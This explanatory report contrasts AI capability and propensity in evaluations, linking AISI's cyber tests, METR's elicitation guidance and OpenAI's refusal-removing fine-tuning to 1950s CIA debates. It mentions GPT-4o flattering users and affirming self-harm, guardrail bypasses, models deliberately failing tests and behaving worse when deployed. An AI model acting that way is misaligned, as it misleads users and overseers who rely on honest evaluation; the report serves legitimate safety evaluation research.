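# What an AI model could do and what it is expected to do: capability and behaviour in evaluations

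## Three different questions about one model

An evaluation of an AI model is a test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to judge risks to the public, and outside researchers run them to check the claims of both. A capability evaluation tests what a model could achieve with given resources and a given effort to draw out its abilities. What the model will usually do is a separate question, much as military analysts distinguish what an enemy can do from what it intends to do.

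In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported how Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview performed on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

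The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI's testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. AISI reported the following month, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

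So the model can carry out such an attack on that network and under those conditions. The ten attempts don't show whether it would start one without being asked, because the testers asked every time. How often successful attacks will happen across all use of the model depends on its tendencies, but also on who the users are, what they want, and which safeguards (refusal training, filters, limits on access) are in place.

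### The model and what people build around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. A chatbot is a system that combines a model with a chat window and usually content filters. An agent is a system that combines a model with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act, look at the result and act again.

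The parts around a model can change what the whole system is able to do. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) describe a model with no ability to attack computers. If the manual for a piece of attack software is added to its standing instructions, the system may now have that ability, even though the model is unchanged. They call a system's tools, access and opportunities for affecting the world its "affordances", and they sort capabilities by the affordances available. For example, a system that could otherwise browse the web cannot do so without an internet connection.

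A test therefore always measures a configuration, which is the model together with its prompt, tools, software, budget, number of attempts and any extra training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists much of this under "operational context" and treats it as part of describing what was tested. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about capability that omits how the testers drew the capability out is really a claim about a testing configuration.

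### Capability, propensity, expected behaviour

Capability is what a model can achieve under stated conditions, whether or not it would normally do so. Elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation occurs when testers draw out less than the model could achieve under the stated conditions, so the score understates its capability.

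Evaluators can easily under-elicit a model by accident. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers lifted the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect across several fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised six models' scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied a lot between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether it comes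 from the model or the setup.

Propensity is a model's tendency to take one action rather than another when it could take either. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused requests for harmful text but produced it for users who found a way around its training. The model was capable of writing the text but had a propensity not to.

Two models can be about equally capable and behave very differently. *Safe, or Simply Incapable* (2026) compares eight agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on ordinary phone tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 52.8%. At risky moments, counting only cases in which the agent took some relevant action, Opus 4.6 chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 31.4%. Across all eight agents, general ability correlated only weakly with safe choices (0.239). The contrast between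 the two agents is more persuasive evidence, because eight agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

Propensities also differ from capabilities in that a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability should never make a model worse at a task that calls for it. They imagine offering a model 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance, or 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless model picks the 500 and an over-cautious one picks the 10, so both do worse on average. This kind of measurement is new. Their method covered four traits when they published it in February 2026, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extended it to others only in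 October.

Expected behaviour is how often a model will do something, averaged over the situations it will actually meet. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, so an event with a low expected rate can still happen tomorrow. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is the core of all evaluation, since people test a system to learn how it will perform after the test. On that view, a capability score is also a prediction, but a conditional one about what would happen if someone set the model up in a certain way and gave it the task.

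### A toy example

The numbers below are invented, except that the first matches AISI's 3 in 10. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts when someone directs it to attack a network, and that it tries such an attack in 2% of ordinary uses, either because a user asked and it complied or because it started one unprompted.

| Question about the toy model | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does one directed attempt succeed? | given | 30% |
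| Does at least one of ten directed attempts succeed? | 1 − 0.7^10 | about 97% |
| Does it try, in an ordinary use? | given | 2% |
| Does a successful attack happen, in an ordinary use? | 0.02 × 0.30 | 0.6% |
| How many successful attacks in 100,000 uses? | 0.006 × 100,000 | 600 |

In the second row, a single attempt fails with probability 0.7, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028. One person could correctly report that the model will almost surely get in, and another could correctly report that 99.4% of uses pass without a successful attack.

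The 97% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, an assumption that can be wrong. Suppose the 30% is an average over many networks, and the model always succeeds on three in ten of them and never on the other seven. Ten attempts on one network then have a 30% chance of producing at least one success, the same as a single attempt. More generally, if *q* is the chance of success on a particular network, the true probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − *q*)^10, which is below 97% whenever *q* varies from network to network.

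Attempts can also affect one another. On a real network, a failed break-in may alert the defenders, who close the gap before the next try. Feedback, by contrast, makes later attempts more likely to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission raised scores by 9.3 points when the models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, and by 25.2 points when they did.

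Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is only about half. McFadyen and colleagues guard against lucky runs by counting a task as within a model's "reach" only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts. They separately report "reliability", the share of attempts on such tasks that succeed.

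The estimate of 600 also has a weakness, because multiplying 2% by 30% assumes that the model succeeds as often in ordinary use as it did under direction in the test. It might succeed more often if it mostly tries when success is easy, or less often if ordinary users give it a fraction of the testers' budget. Links between uses don't change the average, but they can make the count vary much more. With 100,000 independent uses, the count would nearly always fall between 550 and 650. If all the attempts came from one badly designed product built on the model, there might be none for months and then thousands in a week.

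### The maximum and the average

Both ideas fit into one notation. Let *c* stand for a configuration and *s*(*c*) for the model's score in it; here the score is the probability that an attack succeeds. Let *P* be the set of configurations that the evaluators permit, and *u*(*c*) the share of real use that takes place in configuration *c*, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

$$\text{capability} = \max_{c \in P} s(c)$$

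$$\text{expected behaviour} = \sum_{c} u(c)\, s(c)$$

Capability is the highest score that any permitted configuration reaches. Expected behaviour is the average score over the configurations that occur in use, weighted by how common each one is. The toy model has an expected behaviour of 0.006. Its capability is 0.30 if the evaluators permit one attempt, and 0.97 if they permit ten and the attempts are independent.

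Capability therefore has no defined value until someone has stated *P*. Widening *P*, say by allowing more tokens or extra training, can raise the maximum but never lower it. Testers try only some of the configurations in *P*, so their best result is a lower bound, a level the model is shown to reach. An upper bound, a level the model is argued not to exceed, needs further argument. When each configuration gets only a few runs, even the lower bound may be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

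The average cannot exceed the maximum as long as *P* includes every configuration that people go on to use, but users sometimes build a harness that no tester thought of. Calculating the average also requires *u*, which nobody knows before release and which shifts as the users and their habits change. And the average can hide how risk is spread across uses. A 0.6% risk in every use gives the same average as a 30% risk in 2% of uses and none in the rest, though the second problem may be much easier to find and fix.

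Not everyone defines capability as a maximum. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young write that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would usually succeed if it tried. By that definition, the April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts, lacked a capability that an attacker with ten attempts might well have been able to use. Burden uses the term for an underlying property, such as the largest maze that a system can reliably solve, which stays the same however many easy mazes a test contains. This report uses the definition by maximum from here on because it suits questions about what somebody could get out of a model.

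Confusing the maximum with the average leads to bad arguments in both directions. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI reports an argument from some sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence about the average over a short period, but very little about the maximum, since there would also have been no catastrophe if the safeguards held or if few capable attackers tried. We also cannot infer the rate of attacks in the world from 3 successes in 10 directed attempts on an undefended network.

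### Where the two main views part

On one view, evaluators should estimate the most that a model could do and prepare for that. On the other, they should put the weight on what it will do in the settings where people use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young lean towards the second, because they expect limits on ability to stand in the way of dangerous behaviour less and less. Someone can accept every definition above and hold either view. The disagreement turns on questions such as these:

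- How close can testers get to the true maximum, and can any number of failed attempts show that a model cannot do something?
- Does a tendency measured in a test carry over to real use, with different tools, longer tasks and users who behave differently from testers?
- Can a test tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and holds back?
- Whose configuration matters most, the ordinary user's or that of the most determined attacker?
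- Which mistake costs more, restricting a model that would have done no harm or releasing one that goes on to do it?

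## How military intelligence came to list what an enemy can do

In the 1950s, American intelligence officers argued over whether to plan for what an enemy could do or for what it would probably do. The January 1956 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, an internal journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), carried two articles on the question. Abbot Smith, a historian with experience of intelligence estimates, wrote the first. Harold Kehm wrote the second, largely in reply to Smith and to Colonel Sanford Kirtland, who had defended estimating an enemy's intentions in an Air War College thesis in April 1954. Online copies of the articles show only the much later dates when the agency released and posted them, but a letter from the CIA (2019) identifies the issue as Volume 1, Number 2, of 1956.

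### From guessing missions to listing actions

Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* starts from a definition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. They define enemy capabilities as the actions the enemy is physically able to take that would affect one's own mission. These include general courses of action, such as attack, defence and withdrawal, and every particular way of carrying them out. Officers judge what is physically possible from the time and space available, the weather, the terrain, and the strength and position of the enemy's forces.

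In military intelligence, a capability is an action the enemy could take, such as crossing a river with ten divisions. The divisions themselves are a resource. An intelligence officer therefore collects facts about weapons, supplies, training and morale before working out what the enemy could do with them. Test scores for AI models fall between resources and capabilities. A score on mathematics problems is closer to a resource, while a completed attack on a simulated network is closer to a capability.

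Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* describes an older American doctrine in which an intelligence officer estimated the enemy's mission, deduced from it what the enemy might do, and then worked out how this would affect his own side's options. The army dropped this approach after the First World War because it seemed to involve too much clairvoyance. It also came close to urging officers to guess the worst the enemy could do and rely entirely on that guess. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the army's Command and General Staff School supported the change with the example of the German general von Kluck, who in the earlier war had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. An officer who had read von Kluck's intentions correctly that morning could have been wrong by noon. The example shows that intentions can change faster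 than armies can move, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

Under the new doctrine, the intelligence officer listed the enemy's capabilities, and the commander compared each of his own possible plans with every capability on the list before he chose one. Where the evidence allowed, the intelligence officer was also supposed to say how likely the enemy was to use each capability compared with the others, which Kehm thinks people too often forget. So even the official doctrine allowed judgments about what the enemy would do, as long as they came after the list and didn't replace it.

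Smith wanted to extend the doctrine from battlefields to whole countries. He defined a national capability as an action within a foreign nation's power that would affect the security interests of the United States. He warned against confusing a list of such actions with prophecy. Predicting what a nation will do, he wrote, rests on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck". In his view, listing what it can do also takes judgment and some luck, but much less soothsaying, and people can teach and improve the method.

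Smith's argument is about which estimate people can make well, not which matters more, so it holds only where capability is easier to establish than intention. In 1956 he wrote that analysts can generally establish physical incapacity "pretty satisfactorily". Evaluators of AI models find incapacity harder to establish because of under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out something the model can do.

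### Gross and net capability

Smith calls what an actor could do unopposed its gross capability, and what it could do against the opposition it would meet its net capability. One of his examples of gross capability is that the Soviet Union could launch a general war. This would be true whoever would win, even if the West were so strong that starting the war would be suicide. Another is that the Chinese Communists could send about 150,000 troops to Indochina and keep them supplied, leaving aside whether the United States could cut the supply lines. For net capability, he cites an estimate that the Chinese Communists could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed them.

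Gross and net capability can change independently. If the Soviet Union and the United States grow stronger in the same proportion, each gains gross capability but neither gains net capability. If only the Soviet Union weakens, American net capability rises while its gross capability stays the same. In these terms, AISI's test of Mythos Preview on an undefended network measured gross capability. Better defences would lower the model's net capability even if the model stayed the same.

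Smith complains that official estimates often blurred the difference. According to one, Soviet forces had the capability of "overrunning" continental Europe within a relatively short period. This could have meant that they would defeat any Western resistance, or only that they had enough men and supplies to spread across the continent if nobody resisted. According to another, "the Party" almost certainly couldn't seize control of the Japanese government. A reader couldn't tell whether the government was too strong or whether the Party lacked the people to govern Japan even unopposed.

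In Smith's view, policymakers needed net estimates that intelligence officers often could not supply. Military authorities told the officers to leave countermeasures to commanders, and the officers had no access to American war plans. As a result, no national estimate included a judgment of how a Soviet invasion of Europe would probably fare against the forces defending it. Policymakers sometimes made that judgment themselves, off the cuff. Smith thought experienced military men with general knowledge of the plans could do about as well as an elaborate war game in four out of five cases, but he gives no data to support that figure.

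Kehm rejects the terms "gross capability" and "net capability". He argues that gross capabilities are limitless, because without opposition the Soviets could do almost anything, and that nobody in world affairs acts in isolation. He also argues that there is no single net capability. For example, the Soviet ability to stir up a war in Thailand depended on whether Burma and the members of SEATO, an anti-communist alliance, supported Thailand, and on how much support they gave and when. Kehm would drop both adjectives and have officers state the circumstances every time they claim a capability.

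Kehm's main point is right, and it matches the need to state the permitted configurations of an AI model. But an officer can state "nobody resists" as a circumstance, so the point doesn't rule out gross capability. Kehm himself keeps a very similar concept when he calls the stocks of bombs, aircraft and divisions that the Soviets could build by 1959 "basic" capabilities, since other countries couldn't normally interfere with their production.

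The two men also disagree about the Joint Chiefs' definition. Smith takes it to describe gross capabilities, while Kehm insists that capabilities in military usage are always what Smith calls net. A navy handbook that Smith quotes gives his reading some support, since it defines capabilities as what a force can carry out "unless forestalled or prevented". Kehm agrees with Smith that war games would improve estimates, but he wants intelligence officers and planners to play them together, because nobody can be an expert on both sides. An officer who knows little of his own side's plans can still say what resources the enemy will have and roughly how it could use them, but he can't say what the enemy would achieve without knowing what opposition it would face.

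### Improbable, unimportant, impossible

Stating the circumstances still leaves far too many possible actions to list in a readable document. Strict military teaching required an officer to include every capability of any consequence, and some teachers held that commanders had to prepare for each one as if it were certain. Smith calls this last idea "somewhat academic" and doubts that any good commander ever followed it. He says a national estimate may leave out a capability if it is improbable or unimportant, meaning that it would hardly affect American security even if the other country carried it out.

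He then gives three reasons for judging an action improbable:

- It would serve none of the country's aims or would work against them. Britain could conquer Iceland, but Smith knew of no British aim that this would serve in peacetime.
- It would go against the political, moral or psychological pressures on the country's rulers. Smith thought that a preventive war against the Soviet Union was unthinkable for any American government he could foresee.
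- It would bring consequences so bad that the action wouldn't pay.

The last reason rarely removes anything from a list. Most disastrous actions already conflict with a country's aims or with the pressures on its rulers, and the few that remain tend to be too important to omit. Smith's example is a Soviet decision to fight a general war with the United States, which he thought highly improbable but which no estimate of the Soviet Union would have left out. An analyst therefore has to apply his two grounds together, and the more damage an action would do, the more improbable it has to be before the analyst can safely drop it.

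Smith is more cautious about calling an action impossible. He would count every physically possible action as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible". If a nation were morally or psychologically unable to do something, the action wouldn't be a capability, but analysts can rarely establish such an inability. Few people, he writes, would have predicted that Tito could bring himself to turn against Stalin, that the Germans were morally capable of supporting Hitler, or that the United States could abandon isolationism.

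All three of his examples are failures of judgment about character. He doesn't count the times such judgments were right, so the examples can't show how reliable such judgments generally are. They do support the narrower rule that an improbable action shouldn't be treated as impossible. An analyst who classes an action as improbable can revise that judgment when the evidence changes, but has little reason to keep looking after classing it as impossible. Refusals in testing are evidence that an AI model is unlikely to carry out a harmful act in similar conditions, but under Smith's rule they would not justify removing the act from the list of things the model can do.

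Smith thought policymakers should get between two and half a dozen alternatives, with reasons for thinking each one more or less likely, and should decide for themselves which to base policy on. Some national estimates discussed only what the intelligence community believed would happen, which he thought narrowed the list too far.

### Kirtland's case for estimating intentions

Kirtland criticised the capabilities doctrine without dismissing it. According to the CIA journal's review of his thesis, he warned officers against assuming that an enemy will do what an American commander would do in the same position, and against basing a whole estimate on a guess that might be shrewd but wrong. But he argued that the line between capabilities and intentions is harder to draw in practice than in the abstract, and that officers cross it whenever they leave out moves that would defeat the enemy's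 own purpose. The reviewer remarks that if the enemy plainly wants to seize a piece of land, there is little use in reporting that he could also retreat in good order. The reviewer adds that since officers estimate intentions anyway, they should do so consciously. Otherwise they may present speculation about the enemy's mind as confidently as a count of his divisions.

Kehm reports three objections from Kirtland and answers each. One is that decisions based on capabilities are always conservative. Kehm largely concedes this, but says leaders are conservative in matters of life and death and usually should be. He blames the rest on officers who misapply the doctrine. He quotes one who taught his subordinates to choose the plan with the best chance against "the enemy's most dangerous capability". In Kehm's view, that officer had gone back to guessing intentions, because he assumed the enemy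 would use one particular capability.

In an invented example, a commander has to hold a town that the enemy can attack from the north or the south. He can mass his troops in the north or split them. His chances of holding the town are as follows.

| Plan | Enemy attacks from the north | Enemy attacks from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Mass in the north | 85% | 30% |
| Split the force | 60% | 80% |

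With the troops split evenly, the northern attack is the more dangerous one, so a commander who prepares only for that attack will mass in the north. If *p* is the probability that the enemy comes from the north, massing there holds the town with probability 0.30 + 0.55*p*, and splitting holds it with probability 0.80 − 0.20*p*. Massing is the better plan only if *p* is above two-thirds, which means a northern attack must be more than twice as likely as a southern one. The commander's choice therefore depends on a judgement about the enemy's intentions, even though he may believe he is ignoring them and preparing for the worst. Splitting is also the safer plan, because its worst case is a 60% chance of holding the town, compared with 30% for massing.

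In Kehm's proper version of the doctrine, the commander weighs each plan against all of the enemy's capabilities and chooses the one that accomplishes the mission most effectively, even if another is more certain to succeed. A somewhat riskier plan might lose fewer lives or take less time. This is sensible, but it brings the enemy's intentions back in. A commander can compare worst cases without any idea of *p*, but to trade a gain in one case against a loss in another, he has to give the cases some weight.

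Kirtland also objected that a commander who relies on capabilities alone needs "a preponderance of force". Kehm calls this clearly wrong. He says the doctrine works in defence and even in retreat, just as arithmetic still works for somebody in debt, and that in a bad position it identifies the plan that will do the least harm. The table partly supports him, since the weaker commander can still pick the plan with the better worst case.

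But Kehm's answer leaves out the effect of a troop shortage, which Kirtland had noticed. A commander with enough troops to defend both approaches properly would have no need to estimate *p*, but ignoring it when troops are short can reduce the chance of holding the town. If good intelligence puts the chance of a northern attack at 90%, massing holds the town about 80% of the time and splitting only 62%. If that intelligence is wrong and the enemy comes from the south, massing succeeds 30% of the time and splitting 80%. So a shortage of troops makes an estimate of intention more useful and a mistake in it more harmful. The CIA's reviewer concluded more broadly that the traditional doctrine might be out of date, since the United States was no longer strong enough to prepare for everything an enemy could do.

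Kirtland also objected that the doctrine neglects capabilities the enemy will acquire between the estimate and the action. Kehm has the stronger argument on this point. The doctrine calls for a forecast of what the enemy will be able to do at the time of the action, and anyone who thinks such forecasts are impossible would have to give up forecasting intentions too.

But Kehm also criticized officers for padding their lists with remote possibilities that had no bearing on the mission. He added that they tended to make one forecast and consider the job done, although capabilities can shrink as well as grow. By June 1944, the Germans could do far less about a landing in Normandy than anyone could have predicted in September 1943, because the Allies had gained new equipment and forces, Italy was out of the war, and Germany had committed troops elsewhere. An estimate of capability therefore needs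 a date as well as a set of conditions.

In the end, Kehm accepts Kirtland's main thesis that estimates should cover both capabilities and intentions. He points out that army doctrine already required this for strategic intelligence, which concerns whole nations, and that only battlefield estimates played down intentions. He thinks a government's intentions are easier to read than a single commander's, because outsiders can observe the past actions, economic conditions and political pressures that shape them. But he doesn't think anyone could yet measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and he repeats Kirtland's warning that an enemy may deceive.

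He proposes adding a separate paragraph on enemy intentions to the standard form for an estimate. It would either give the evidence that the enemy meant to use a particular capability or state that there were no reliable indications. Readers could then see which conclusions rested on physical facts and which on judgments about the enemy's intentions. Smith would probably have had little objection, since he too wanted policymakers to see the alternatives and the reasons for ranking them.

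### Threat as a product

Two years later, the political scientist J. David Singer put the two estimates into one formula. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' saying that threat equals capability times intent to what appears to be its source, an article that Singer published in 1958 about disarmament:

$$\text{threat perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

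Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent to give perceived threat, so the perceived threat falls to zero if either estimate does. A state can feel safe beside a heavily armed neighbour that it trusts, or beside a hostile neighbour with no weapons. Singer proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat eventually faded because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

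Multiplying capability by intent causes problems when intent is close to zero. Suppose we score capability from 0 to 100 and intent from 0 to 1. At an intent of 0.01, doubling capability from 50 to 100 raises the threat only from 0.5 to 1, but correcting the estimate of intent from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the threat by five. The same correction from 0.50 to 0.54 would raise it by only 8%. The formula therefore gives a powerful actor its lowest threat scores when those scores are most sensitive to errors in intent, which Smith and Kehm both thought harder to estimate than capability.

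An intent estimate of exactly zero is worse still, because then no amount of capability makes any difference. Smith refused to call anything impossible, which amounts to a rule against entering zero for intent. The formula also treats capability and intent as independent, and they may not be. A state that acquires the means to seize a territory may start to want it, so a low estimate of intent can go out of date just as capability rises.

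### The most likely and the most dangerous

American military planners today commonly identify two possible enemy courses of action, the "most likely" and the "most dangerous". Both ideas already appear in Kehm's article, in the duty to report relative probability and in the officer who planned against the most dangerous capability. A staff has to estimate intentions to name the most likely course, and rank capabilities by the harm each would do to name the most dangerous. Kehm complained that the officer staked everything on one capability, and working on both courses guards against that mistake.

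A list of only the most likely and the most dangerous courses can leave out the one with the greatest expected harm. Suppose an enemy has three options. The first has a probability of 70% and would do 10 units of harm, the second 25% and 60 units, and the third 5% and 100 units. Multiplying probability by harm gives 7, 15 and 5, so the second option, which the list would omit, accounts for more than half of the expected harm. Evaluators of an AI model could make the same mistake if they studied only ordinary users and the most determined attackers, and overlooked moderately skilled attackers.

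## The case for estimating the most a model could do

Evaluators of AI models adopted a division much like the military one in May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, which the paper puts at roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully.

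The group, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted both kinds of test, but it also offered a simple rule that puts capability first. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm "assuming misuse and/or misalignment", meaning that somebody directs it to do harm or that it does harm unprompted. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. Under this rule, a model that lacks the abilities is cleared of these risks without any evidence about its behaviour.

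Good behaviour is also hard to prove. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, a model may write that it doesn't object to being shut down, but testers learn little from this about what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Testers would have to check its behaviour across a very wide range of settings. A single completed attack, by contrast, shows that the attack is possible.

### Why tests of ordinary use can understate the danger

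Developers can't foresee everything users will try. Shevlane and colleagues expected users to find new applications and new ways of prompting after release, and expected models to gain abilities by using later models as tools. They give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Any estimate based on how people used GPT-3 in its first months would have missed this improvement.

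Another reason is that a developer can lose control of the model. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and train it further. Outsiders may steal the weights, the developer may publish them, or its own staff may modify them. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published guidelines for elicitation that gave these possibilities as a reason to measure a model's "full capabilities". METR added that even when the weights are secure, it is "hard to upper-bound what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling". It also worried that a developer might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while the model kept most of the underlying ability.

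A model's refusals are an especially weak guide to what a determined user could get from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition that turned up more than 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 AI products. A user with access to the weights can remove refusals almost entirely with a little extra training.

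METR's guidelines turn these reasons into a procedure. Testers first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and then sort its remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have easy fixes that work on almost any task. METR includes software bugs, ethical refusals, and answers that the model submits unchecked with plenty of budget left. Testers repair these and rerun the task, or simply count the attempt as a success.
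- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to fix them on practice tasks, but let them stand if they turn up in the final test.
- Tradeoffs are failures where a fix for one task could cause trouble on others. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Testers can treat these as spurious or try to train them away on the practice tasks.

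Suppose a model completes four tasks out of ten, refuses three, fails one because of a software crash and gets two wrong through bad reasoning. Its ordinary score is 40%. If the testers count the refusals and the crash as successes, its score becomes 80%. That may be too high, since the model might have failed some of those four tasks even without the refusals and the crash, so rerunning them is better where possible. Someone studying the model's behaviour would treat the three refusals as the main finding. When METR made its recommendations, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

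This aim has since become common. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited research proposals on the principle that capability evaluations should seek "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". Reviewers now check developers against a similar standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades how well developers justify that their elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. One framework scored 50% on this point because it listed suitable techniques, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but never related them to what an attacker would do.

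According to Bengio and colleagues, testers now try to get closer to the most a model could do by using "helpful-only" versions, which have no refusal training, giving models tools, and making small changes to the weights. They still regard the result as only a lower bound. Whether testers can ever establish an upper bound is a separate dispute.

One example used to argue for maximum estimates fits that argument poorly. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed how readily its model GPT-4o would flatter users and affirm unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The model did this in ordinary conversations, so measuring its usual behaviour better would have been a more natural way to catch the problem than looking for the most it could do.

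### A number that bounds a risk

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer defines the idea of a maximum more exactly. He admits that he can't draw a precise line between skills and propensities, so he offers a working definition: a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on how particular models in a particular deployment will score on some measure of risk. He describes four steps, which an invented example can illustrate. A company hosts a model and wants to limit how many outside networks its users break into with the model's help.

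1. **Risk metric.** The company decides what to count, here the number of networks that users break into each month.
2. **Proxy task.** It builds a task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, such as an attack on a simulated network.
3. **Elicitation.** Skilled testers look for the setup in which the model does best. They reach a success rate of 30% per attempt.
4. **Extrapolation.** The company works out what the test result implies for the risk metric. If its account limits allow at most 1,000 attempts a month, it should expect no more than 300 successful break-ins.

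In symbols, if users can make at most *n* attempts and none of them can succeed with a probability above *s*, then

$$\text{expected break-ins} \le n \times s$$

The bound holds however many users want to attack somebody, so the company doesn't need to estimate anyone's intentions. But both numbers have to be right. The bound fails if real networks are easier to attack than the simulated one, if some users are better at elicitation than the testers, or if attackers get around the account limits.

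Clymer's bound also depends on the deployment. If the company halves the permitted attempts, the bound falls to 150 even though the model is the same. The bound is therefore closer to what Smith called net capability, which takes opposition into account, than to gross capability.

This approach depends heavily on elicitation, in which testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model. They can do so only if they are at least as capable as those people. Clymer imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the whole pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The same team couldn't stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. He proposes forecasting those improvements and repeating the tests as new methods appear. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer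 can still restrict it after a bad result. He also wants testers to allow for a model that behaves worse in deployment than it did in testing, which is a harder problem.

### OpenAI's attempt to measure a maximum

A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can't take the weights back, so it has to anticipate before release how others could improve the model. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would change the model first, so the OpenAI researchers did this themselves and kept the modified versions private.

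They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and trained others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety rules call for stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

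The extra training brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the version trained for biology scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. Some of that gain came from new skill, but testing only the released model would have suggested that it had no relevant ability.

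Even so, the biology version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Training for cybersecurity barely improved performance. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every model tested failed all the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker privately searching published code for flaws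 could perhaps make that many attempts, but one who tried it on a live network would risk discovery.

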